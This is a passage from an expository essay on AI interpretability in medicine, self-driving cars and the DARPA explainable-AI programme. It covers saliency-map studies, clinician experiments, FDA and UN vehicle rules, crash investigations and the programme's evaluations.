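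Selvaraju and colleagues developed Grad-CAM on everyday photographs and tested it with online workers, so its design does not reflect medical constraints. *Explainable AI in medicine* describes the field's methods as mainly adopted or adapted from computer vision, which fits the citation pattern that Jacovi found. Medicine provided many users for saliency maps and a reason to publish them.

Heat maps have helped researchers find shortcuts, which are clues that predict the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two places but only about 0.82 on images from Indiana.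 Guessing "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai image would have scored about 0.86 on the combined data, because most of the pneumonia cases came from there. The network could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, and heat maps showed one way it might do so, by highlighting the corner of the image where technicians place a small metal marker.

Similar problems appeared during the pandemic in COVID-19 detectors, many of which were trained on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (a co-inventor of SHAP) reported in 2021 that such models did almost perfectly on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. The researchers confirmed the finding with a second network that altered X-rays to make the detector more or less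 likely to classify them as COVID-19, and it changed some of the same markers.

In both studies, testing on images from other hospitals showed that a network had failed, and the maps helped researchers work out why. The maps worked well here because a marker in a corner is plainly not part of a lung. If a network recognised a hospital by the overall contrast of its images, a map of regions would show nothing suspicious.

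Using the maps to locate disease is more demanding. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays showing ten conditions. Radiologists had outlined each abnormality, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. One measure was overlap, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the human benchmark. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid.

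Low overlap could be the fault of either the map or the network. A faithful map of a network that relies on metal markers should overlap little with the disease, while a map that always highlighted the lungs could score well without reflecting the network at all.

### The "false hope" argument and replies to it

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam published an article in *The Lancet Digital Health* that called explanations of individual medical predictions a false hope. They argued that a heat map shows where a network found evidence, but not what the evidence was. A bright patch over the lower left lung might mean that the network detected fluid, the edge of the heart, or a texture that no doctor would recognise. The doctor has to fill in the missing reason and will tend to supply a sensible one, a problem they called the interpretability gap.

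They also pointed out that an explanation method can make mistakes, and that usually nobody measures how often. A doctor who doubts a prediction gains little from a second algorithm that is less tested than the first. They recommended thorough testing on data from the same hospital and from others as a more direct way to address safety and fairness. They still thought explanations could be useful to developers and auditors, who look for patterns across many cases instead of relying on one heat map to treat one patient.

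One reply is that testing also has gaps. A hospital's test data can contain the same shortcut as the training data, and nobody can test a system at every hospital that might buy it. Some faults, like the asthma pattern, make a model more accurate on past records, so more testing on those records would not expose them. The article accounts for this by leaving explanations to developers, but a hospital may have no developer who checks how the system behaves on the hospital's patients.

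Rudin would reply that the argument applies only to post hoc explanations. An additive model does not have this interpretability gap, since its graph for asthma shows both which feature counted and by how much. Such models help with tables of patient data but not yet with raw images. A third reply is that some methods explain an image by showing similar past cases or naming medical concepts, such as an irregular border, and so give more information about what a network found. Experiments can test whether doctors make better decisions with these methods.

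### Experiments with clinicians

In December 2023, Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues published in *JAMA* the largest experiment on whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

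Participants reviewed nine cases. According to The Hospitalist, the first two came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. In three of the six AI cases the model was reasonably accurate, and in the other three the researchers had deliberately biased it. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

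One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another predicted heart failure in overweight patients, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its heat map highlighted body fat.

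Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. With AI, their accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps may help somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians worse off than with no AI.

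The faults were harder to recognise than the snow in LIME's husky experiment. A clinician had to notice that the bright areas lay on bone, work out that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, and distrust a prediction that could still be correct. Clinicians may do better with real patients, whom they can examine again, or worse when they are in a hurry.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested explanations that showed parts of training images resembling parts of a new one. This is closer to how a clinician might reason than a heat map alone. Nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well.

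The participants' average error in estimating fetal age was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant. The stages always came in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain. Some participants got worse when they saw the explanations. The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so on average the participants would have done better by copying it. They trusted it no more after seeing explanations, and by the end of the study they were less willing to use such tools in their own work than at the start. However, these clinicians don't normally estimate fetal age by eye, and ten people are too few to detect a small benefit.

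Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 used heat maps or other attributions, and 33 had ten clinicians or fewer. Most studies reported that explanations increased trust, and 23 of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions reported an improvement. But of the six studies that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a wrong prediction, only two found a benefit, while two found harm and the other two found no effect or a mixed one.

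The better studies also help separate the effect of the AI from that of the explanation. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map added. The gain from the map was again not significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that the maps prompted were wrong. In another study, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancers became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. When 45 emergency physicians used a system with Grad-CAM maps on real patients, their diagnoses did not change. Another trial in real clinical use, at three centres, did find better diagnoses.

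Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or medical concepts do better than heat maps. That seems plausible, because comparing cases requires a clinician to think about alternatives, but the evidence is limited. The strongest supporting study compared counterfactual images with two kinds of attribution in 118 people who were not medical experts. Several of the others had fewer than 20 participants. Overall, the experiments show fairly consistently that clinicians like explanations and that accurate predictions help them, but there is little reason to expect that a heat map will protect a patient when the prediction is wrong.

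### What the FDA asks for

American law rewards some medical software for explaining itself. Section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016, takes certain decision-support programs out of the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, then has no say over them. A program must meet four conditions, listed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current text:

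1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

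The fourth condition is a legal reason to make software explainable, and the first limits where it applies. Software that reads X-rays remains a device however well its output is explained, so a heat map can't exempt it. The additive pneumonia model uses age, test results and findings that somebody has already read off the X-ray, so it would probably pass the first two conditions. It might still count as a device because the decision is urgent. The FDA continues to regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, an example given in the guidance.

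The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued the current version on 29 January. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the agency made the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to cut regulation and promote innovation in AI, although the revised text doesn't mention AI.

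The new text makes the fourth condition easier to meet. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) reports that a summary of the software's general approach is now enough if it lets the intended users understand the basis of the recommendation. Urgent decisions no longer automatically rule out an exemption, but they count against one under the fourth condition, because a clinician without time to think is more likely to follow the software blindly. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists what makers should explain in plain language, including the method, the data sources, the software's limitations and how they validated it.

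Most of this is documentation that a company can write once. It is closer to the general description of a system that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi found in the GDPR than to an explanation of one patient's result, although the FDA also wants the output to include patient-specific information. A program that applies a published guideline can meet the fourth condition by citing the guideline. Companies therefore have a legal reason to prefer simple, well-documented software, but little legal reason to use LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM. LIME and Grad-CAM were already public when Congress passed the act.

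For software that remains a device, the FDA mainly asks whether it is safe and effective. Most AI products reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. That requires evidence of performance, but not necessarily a clinical trial or an explanation. On 7 January 2026 the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). It asked for less explanation from some software in the same week.

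The rules for newer systems are unfinished. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor 2026) reports that over the coming year the agency plans to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI.

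### A trial that tested outcomes

London proposed testing what a system achieves instead of relying on explanations, and a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening is an example of such a test. From 2021 to 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara. Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

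Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and marks on suspicious lumps and calcium deposits, but no explanation of why the system had marked a spot or what had raised the score. Like a heat map, the marks show a location but leave the radiologist to judge what is there.

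| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The AI group had no more false alarms, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in interim results. Cancers that appear between screenings matter most here, because they include those that screening missed and are often aggressive. The AI group had 12% fewer of them. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was no worse than standard reading.

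The trial can't show whether the marks helped, because every radiologist in the AI group received the score, the marks and the new division of work together. It also didn't measure deaths. Its results apply to one product in one country's screening programme, and given Zech's X-ray study, they may not hold in clinics with different machines and patients. The main results came nearly five years after the first enrolment, and a company could replace its software several times in that period.

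A trial like this could not have replaced the asthma rule as a way to find the neural network's fault. The researchers of the 1990s were choosing a model to take into a clinical trial, and a trial might have revealed the fault only after the network had sent people with asthma home and some had died. In Sweden, a radiologist still read every mammogram and could overrule the score, so the researchers could safely begin the trial without knowing how the system produced the score.

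## Self-driving cars: visual explanations, crash investigations and vehicle rules

The person supervising a self-driving test car, like the Swedish radiologists, has to overrule the system when it is wrong, but may have only a second or two to do it. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the abstract for the 2017 NIPS symposium, called for methods of understanding such systems' "rare but costly mistakes".

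How hard it is to explain a self-driving car's decisions depends on how engineers build the software. Most systems of the time used separate modules to detect and label objects, predict where each would go, and plan the car's path. Engineers decided what passed between the modules, so they could read it. An end-to-end network instead turns camera images directly into driving commands. The first attempt, ALVINN, dates from the late 1980s, and the chip company NVIDIA returned to the idea in 2016 with a network now called PilotNet. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) explains that hand-made interfaces between modules can lose information the next stage needs. But without those interfaces, engineers lose the intermediate outputs they could read.

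As a compromise, a 2015 system used a network to estimate a few readable quantities, such as the distance to the car in front, and a simple controller to steer by them. According to *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017), this made control at least 40% less accurate. Researchers who wanted to keep the accuracy of end-to-end networks had to find ways to explain them.

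### NVIDIA's highlighted pixels

PilotNet takes one image from a front-facing camera and outputs one number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn the car should make. On a straight road, 1/r is zero. NVIDIA trained the network on images paired with a human driver's steering. NVIDIA added altered images that showed the car off-centre, each paired with a steering command that would bring it back to the middle of the lane.

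Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, wanted to improve the system and to build trust that it used the right cues. Like Grad-CAM, their method builds a heat map from the grids that a network's filtering layers produce, but it uses all five layers:

1. Average the grids within each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
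2. Enlarge the top layer's grid to the size of the one below.
3. Multiply the two together, cell by cell.
4. Repeat with each lower layer until the result is as large as the image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

The method multiplies activity across levels, so an area stays bright only if it was active at every level. It highlighted lane markings and the bases of other cars. On roads without markings, it highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge, and it ignored a pedestrian crossing line. It also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, a type that Bojarski and colleagues believed was not in the training data.

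This method stops before the three final layers, which turn the patterns into a steering command, so it can't show whether an object made the car steer left or right, or whether it affected the steering at all. Grad-CAM, by contrast, weights its grids by their effect on the output.

Bojarski and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on 200 images, shifting the highlighted pixels plus a 30-pixel margin sideways while leaving the rest of the image in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. This is good evidence that the highlighted areas contained what the network steered by, but weaker evidence that the method located those things precisely. The 2016 version of the network took in images only 66 pixels high, so a 30-pixel margin would cover much of the picture.

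The method was fast enough to run on the test car's computer, which displayed the highlighted image on a monitor while the car drove. *Deep Steering* (2017) applied the same method to another steering network within months.

### Attention maps and a test by blanking

Kim and Canny built the explanation into the network. Their model processes video frames of 80 × 160 pixels into 200 regions, each described by 64 numbers. At every step it gives each region i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

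αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The network multiplies each region's numbers by the region's weight before predicting the steering. The weights form an attention map when drawn over the image. Dark areas have weights near zero, so they can hardly affect the steering. Bright areas may also have no effect, since later parts of the network can ignore them. Kim and Canny compare this to a driver who notices something at the edge of vision and has to look at it to find out that it is only a bush.

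To remove such areas, they scattered 500 points over the map, more densely where it was bright, and grouped nearby points into blobs. They then blanked out one blob at a time, ran the network again, and kept only the blobs whose removal made the prediction worse. They discarded 62% of the blobs on one set of recordings and 58% on another, so most of the areas highlighted by an unfiltered attention map did not help the prediction.

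The explanations barely affected accuracy. On three sets of recordings, about 16 hours in all, a network without attention differed from the human driver's steering by an average of 2.54, 1.27 and 4.12 degrees. The best versions with attention differed by 2.44, 1.18 and 4.15 degrees.

Blanking one blob at a time can fail when two blobs do the same job. If the network can steer by either the left or the right lane marking, removing one changes little, so the test could discard both. Attention maps were also less useful on some other networks. When *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added ordinary attention to a driving network called ChauffeurNet, the maps were vague and did not make the network easier to interpret.

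Kim and Canny expected passengers, insurers, police and developers to need these explanations, but they did not test the maps on any of them.

### Reasons written by onlookers

A passenger may prefer a written explanation to a heat map. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues built the BDD-X dataset from 6,984 dashboard videos of people driving, about 77 hours in total. They asked online workers who knew US driving rules to imagine being a driving instructor and write what the driver did and why, for example "The car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway".

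Their system has two parts. A controller with an attention map predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. A second network takes in the video and the controller's predictions and writes the sentence. Kim and colleagues distinguish rationalisations, which only make an action sound reasonable, from introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state. They built three versions to compare them:

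| Version | What the text network looks at | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | Whatever it finds useful | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | Exactly the regions the controller weighted | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | Its own choice, with a penalty for departing from the controller's map | 66.0% |

Three people judged each of 250 clips, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of them approved it. The gap between the best version and the rationalisation is only five clips, which could easily be due to chance. But the aligned versions scored better on automatic measures that compare their output with the workers' sentences.

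Neither measure tests whether an explanation is true of the network. The judges rated whether a reason suited the video, and the automatic scores measured how closely it resembled what an onlooker had written about a human driver. The system also learned to explain its own actions from onlookers' guesses about human drivers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ground truth was impossible to obtain. In one of their examples, the controller's attention was on a slow car ahead, but the rationalisation was that the car was turning right.

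*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes later work in which text explanations increased trust and people found object-based explanations more persuasive than pixel-based ones. It also warns that explanations do not necessarily correlate with decisions. When they don't, the extra trust makes a passenger less safe.

### What investigators used after two crashes

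On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a lorry that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used data downloaded from the car to establish that the driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The road-safety regulator NHTSA found in the same records that the emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver's last recorded action was to set the cruise control to 74 mph less than two minutes before the crash.

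The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017). Autopilot's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Investigators could explain why the car had not braked without looking inside a network, because NHTSA concluded that the braking system could not be expected to handle vehicles crossing the car's path.

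The car had no standard event data recorder, which US rules did not require, and nobody sold a tool for reading the data it did store. Investigators therefore had to rely on Tesla to supply the data in usable form, according to a document published by Electronic Design. The NTSB later recommended that the government define which data are needed to understand automated systems after a crash.

The Tempe crash is a better test of whether explanation methods were needed, because the software was meant to do all the driving. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Its software was modular and stored the label and predicted path of every object it detected. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

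| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
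| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a crash within the software's braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Under those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph, a distance it covered in just over two seconds at that speed. It could therefore still have stopped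 when it first labelled her a bicycle, if it had predicted her path correctly.

The operator had been looking down towards a mobile phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety culture.

The NTSB's account is based on these logs, a playback of the sensor data, video from inside the car and interviews about how the software worked. Its technical report on the software, *Vehicle Automation Report*, mentions no saliency map, attention map or other interpretability method. The closest thing to an experiment was Uber's replay of the recorded sensor data through a later version of the software. Uber reported that this version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it.

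The logs don't show why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle a vehicle. An attribution method might have helped to explain this, but Uber's repairs didn't depend on the explanation. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed and no longer delayed braking, so mislabelling a pedestrian was less dangerous. A similar log from PilotNet would have contained only images and steering commands, so investigators would have had much more use for a method like Kim and Canny's.

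### Recorders, tests and safety cases

Vehicle rules have mostly dealt with such problems by requiring better records and more evidence of safety. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. The car must record when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre, so that investigators can tell whether the human or the system was driving. Manufacturers must also describe the system's functions and safety concept to the approval authority, but they don't have to explain a network's individual decisions.

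On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It voted on the same requirements twice, once for each of two treaties with different members. Only the 1958 treaty, which the United States and China have not joined, lets a car approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks (The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The version under that treaty, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Member countries have six months from 30 July to object, and more than a fifth must object to stop it (United Nations notice, 2026).

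The rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes this approach, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main duties:

- run an audited system for managing safety
- test in simulation, on a track and on real roads
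- write the safety case
- monitor the vehicles after sale and report problems

The cars must also record safety-relevant data. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

The listed duties do not include explaining a network's decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral", so the rules should apply equally to a modular system and an end-to-end network. A manufacturer could cite interpretability results in its safety case, but could probably make the case with test results and road data alone. This may change, since a separate UN group is preparing a reference document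 on AI in vehicles for June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The international standards body ISO has come closest to addressing explainability. Its voluntary specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, was published in December 2024. It lists explainability, along with robustness, among the properties that developers may need to turn into safety requirements. Engineers therefore have a reason to consider explainability, but the specification does not require them to explain each decision the AI makes.

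### Driving models that state their reasons

BDD-X found new uses after large language models made fluent explanations easy to produce. *X-Blocks* (2026) calls it a benchmark for explainable self-driving and draws on 16,392 of its explanations, which average about 14 words. DriveGPT4, a 2023 model trained partly on BDD-X, takes in video, answers questions about the car's behaviour and predicts its speed and turning angle. The same year, the British company Wayve presented LINGO-1, which commented on driving and was trained on remarks expert drivers made at the wheel. This avoided one weakness of BDD-X, because the drivers knew what they were trying to do, but their remarks still didn't describe what a network computed.

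More recent models write a reason first, then use it as an input when they plan the car's path. In principle, this makes the reason part of the computation, and researchers can test it much as Kim and Canny tested their blobs, by removing the text and checking whether the path changes. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) ran this test on models trained to reason before planning. Removing information about the car's own motion and route made the plans much worse, but removing the reasoning made little difference to their quality, so the reasoning seems to have been largely a by-product.

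Another 2025 study, DriveBench, tested 12 vision-language models on questions about driving scenes. When the researchers degraded or removed the images, the models often still gave plausible answers, which they must have based on general knowledge and the wording of the question. A reader could not tell from such an answer that the model had not used the camera images.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, released in late 2025, tries to fix this in training by rewarding the model when its stated reason matches the path it plans. NVIDIA reported that the reward raised consistency between reasons and paths by 37%, and that a model trained with reasons planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than one trained on paths alone. The better planning suggests that the reasons influence the path, at least during training. The higher consistency is weaker evidence of this, because a model that chose a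 path first and then wrote a matching reason would also score well.

### Which methods needed cars

Introductions to interpretability papers often mention self-driving cars, and interest in the cars attracted research. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, observe that work on explaining navigation systems grew alongside interest in self-driving vehicles. However, they attribute the wider rise in explainable robots and agents to general pressure for explainability and to government initiatives such as the GDPR.

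Most of the techniques came from work on other problems. Researchers had already used attention maps for image captioning, and a 2016 system had generated written reasons for identifying a bird's species. NVIDIA's method would work on any network with filtering layers. Cars did influence its design, because Bojarski and colleagues wanted a method that was simple enough to run on the car's computer and showed finer detail than a coarse heat map. Cars also made the method easier to check. If the network steers by a lane marking, moving the marking should change the steering by a predictable amount, and few other uses offer such a direct test.

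BDD-X, a data set rather than a method, is the clearest example of interpretability work that would not exist without self-driving cars. Physical attacks such as altered stop signs belong to the research on adversarial examples. Kim and Canny had named law enforcement and insurers among the people who would need their explanations, but when the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash a year later, it asked Uber for the logs.

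## The DARPA explainable AI programme

The operator in Uber's test car had to judge when to rely on a machine, and the US military expected many of its own people to face the same problem. Its research agency, DARPA, formulated the programme in 2015. It published a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016 and gave bidders until 1 November. Research ran from May 2017 to 2021.

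David Gunning, the programme's manager, briefed bidders the day after the call came out. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told them that the explanations were for an end user who depends on a system's recommendations or actions and has to decide how far to trust them. Such a user might ask "Why did you do that?" or "When can I trust you?" An intelligence analyst, for example, can ignore a bad recommendation if they recognise it as bad. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, never uses the lender's model and mainly wants to challenge or change its output.

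Gunning expected to fund 8 to 12 teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, plus one team of psychologists. DARPA chose eleven teams, which at those rates would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, not counting the psychologists or the evaluators. These are planning figures, and actual spending may have been different. Even the low end was a lot of money for a subject that had received little attention at the main conferences in 2015.

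### Eleven teams and three strategies

DARPA set two kinds of problem. In data analytics, a model flags items in images, video and text, and an analyst decides which are worth reporting. In autonomy, a model learns to control a simulated vehicle, such as a drone, and an operator decides which future missions to give it. DARPA's programme web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, presents these as two military needs that also cover two main types of machine learning: classification, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Five teams worked on analytics, three on autonomy and three on both.

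There were also three technical strategies. The examples come from the full list of teams that Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented six months into the research:

| Strategy | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep explanation | Change a deep network so that it learns features people can understand, or add a part that explains it | Raytheon BBN's team labelled individual neurons and traced the most active path through a network |
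| Interpretable models | Learn a more structured model that people can read | A team led by UT Dallas used probabilistic logic, which lets users inspect and correct the model |
| Model induction | Experiment on a finished model and infer a simpler one from its behaviour | Charles River Analytics built causal models of what a trained system had learned |

Model induction was a new name for an existing approach, inferring an explainable model from the behaviour of a black box. TREPAN had done this in the 1990s, and LIME had done it for single predictions six months before DARPA's call for proposals. Gunning listed six of the eleven teams under deep explanation, so most teams were working on making deep networks explainable.

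Gunning justified the portfolio with a chart that ranked deep learning as the most accurate method but the hardest to understand, with decision trees at the opposite end. The teams were to produce methods that improved on both accuracy and clarity. The chart was labelled "notional" because it was not based on measurements, and Rudin criticised it for this in her 2019 article against explaining black boxes. The criticism is fair for tables of meaningful data, as the FICO challenge and the pneumonia model showed. The chart is more plausible for video and drones, which DARPA was funding. The agency was still showing the chart five years after introducing it, and had added the programme's own techniques beyond the original frontier without providing any data.

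Although the programme was military, its teams proposed to work mostly with civilian test material, including cooking videos, questions about films, *Minecraft* and *StarCraft*. The material closest to a weapon system was ArduPilot, a free drone simulator.

### A protocol for testing explanations

DARPA told bidders in advance how it would judge an explanation, which set the programme apart from most research on the subject. Gunning's framework had five measures:

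| Measure | What the evaluators want to know |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Does the user find the explanation clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Can the user predict what the system will do, and name its strengths and weaknesses? |
| Task performance | Does the user make better decisions with the explanation? |
| Trust assessment | Does the user rely on the system when it deserves it, and not otherwise? |
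| Correctability (extra credit) | Can the user find errors and help to fix them? |

DARPA's framework predates Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of testing by half a year, and it is stricter than the evaluations in many later papers. Under its trust measure, an explanation fails if it makes people trust a faulty system more. LIME's husky experiment would have passed, because trust in the bad classifier fell.

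The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the conditions that teams were to compare: the system with its explanations, the same system without them, a version with partial explanations, and a conventional system that could not produce explanations. The second condition matters most because without it, a study can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of a good prediction.

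A separate team, led by Robert Hoffman of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was to tell the engineers what psychologists knew about explanation. One member was William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations in the 1970s. DARPA wanted a review of theories within a year, then a computational model that could predict how good an explanation would be, with the software due at the end of the programme. The review appeared in 2019, but the software is harder to find. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists a dozen or so publications from this work, mostly reviews, principles and advice on running experiments. The list covers only work Clancey contributed to, but it looks as if nobody managed to turn the psychology of explanation into a program that makes predictions.

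### What 12,700 participants showed

By July 2021 the teams had tested their systems on about 12,700 people, according to Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a talk by the DARPA manager then in charge. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked through it alone, typically as paid online workers. Turek's main conclusions, several of which go back to a report on the first round of evaluations in 2019, were these:

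- Users prefer a system that explains its decisions to one that only gives them.
- An explanation improves performance only if the task is hard enough for the user to need it.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make performance worse.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The measures can change over time.

The second and third conclusions imply that explanations help only on a fairly narrow range of tasks, because the user already knows the answer on an easy task and may find the explanation too much to absorb on a difficult one. That could explain why so many experiments outside the programme found little or no benefit.

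The fourth conclusion is the most important for the military, and I'd treat it with the most caution. In the *JAMA* experiment, heat maps gave clinicians little protection against a biased model. The DARPA teams mostly tested their own explanations on tasks they had chosen, whereas the *JAMA* researchers planted faults that were hard to recognise. Turek gave no effect sizes for any of the five conclusions, so we can't tell how large the benefit was when the AI was wrong.

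Rutgers University, working with GE Healthcare, studied a model that read chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a common battlefield injury in which air leaks into the space around the lung. The team explained the model's readings by showing similar training images. An algorithm chose the images to teach the user as efficiently as possible. Radiologists could predict the model's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition, which is a clear success on the mental-model measure. Whether this would help patients depends on what radiologists do when they expect the model to be wrong, which is a question of task performance.

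Researchers at Oregon State University studied people watching an AI play a strategy game. They compared four set-ups: no explanation, a saliency map, a display of the rewards the AI expected from each move, and both together. No set-up was clearly best. The researchers suspected that users struggled to form a coherent picture of the AI because it lacked a coherent model of the game. Others in the programme similarly concluded that many agents trained by reinforcement learning seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle and poorly suited to explanation.

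Oregon State had more success by changing what users did with the explanations. The US Army holds after-action reviews, in which soldiers go over what they planned, what happened and why. The researchers adapted these reviews into a fixed series of steps for assessing an AI. People who followed the steps found more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning than people who had only the explanations, and fewer of the flaws they reported were false alarms. This is one of the few methods in the programme whose design reflects its military funding.

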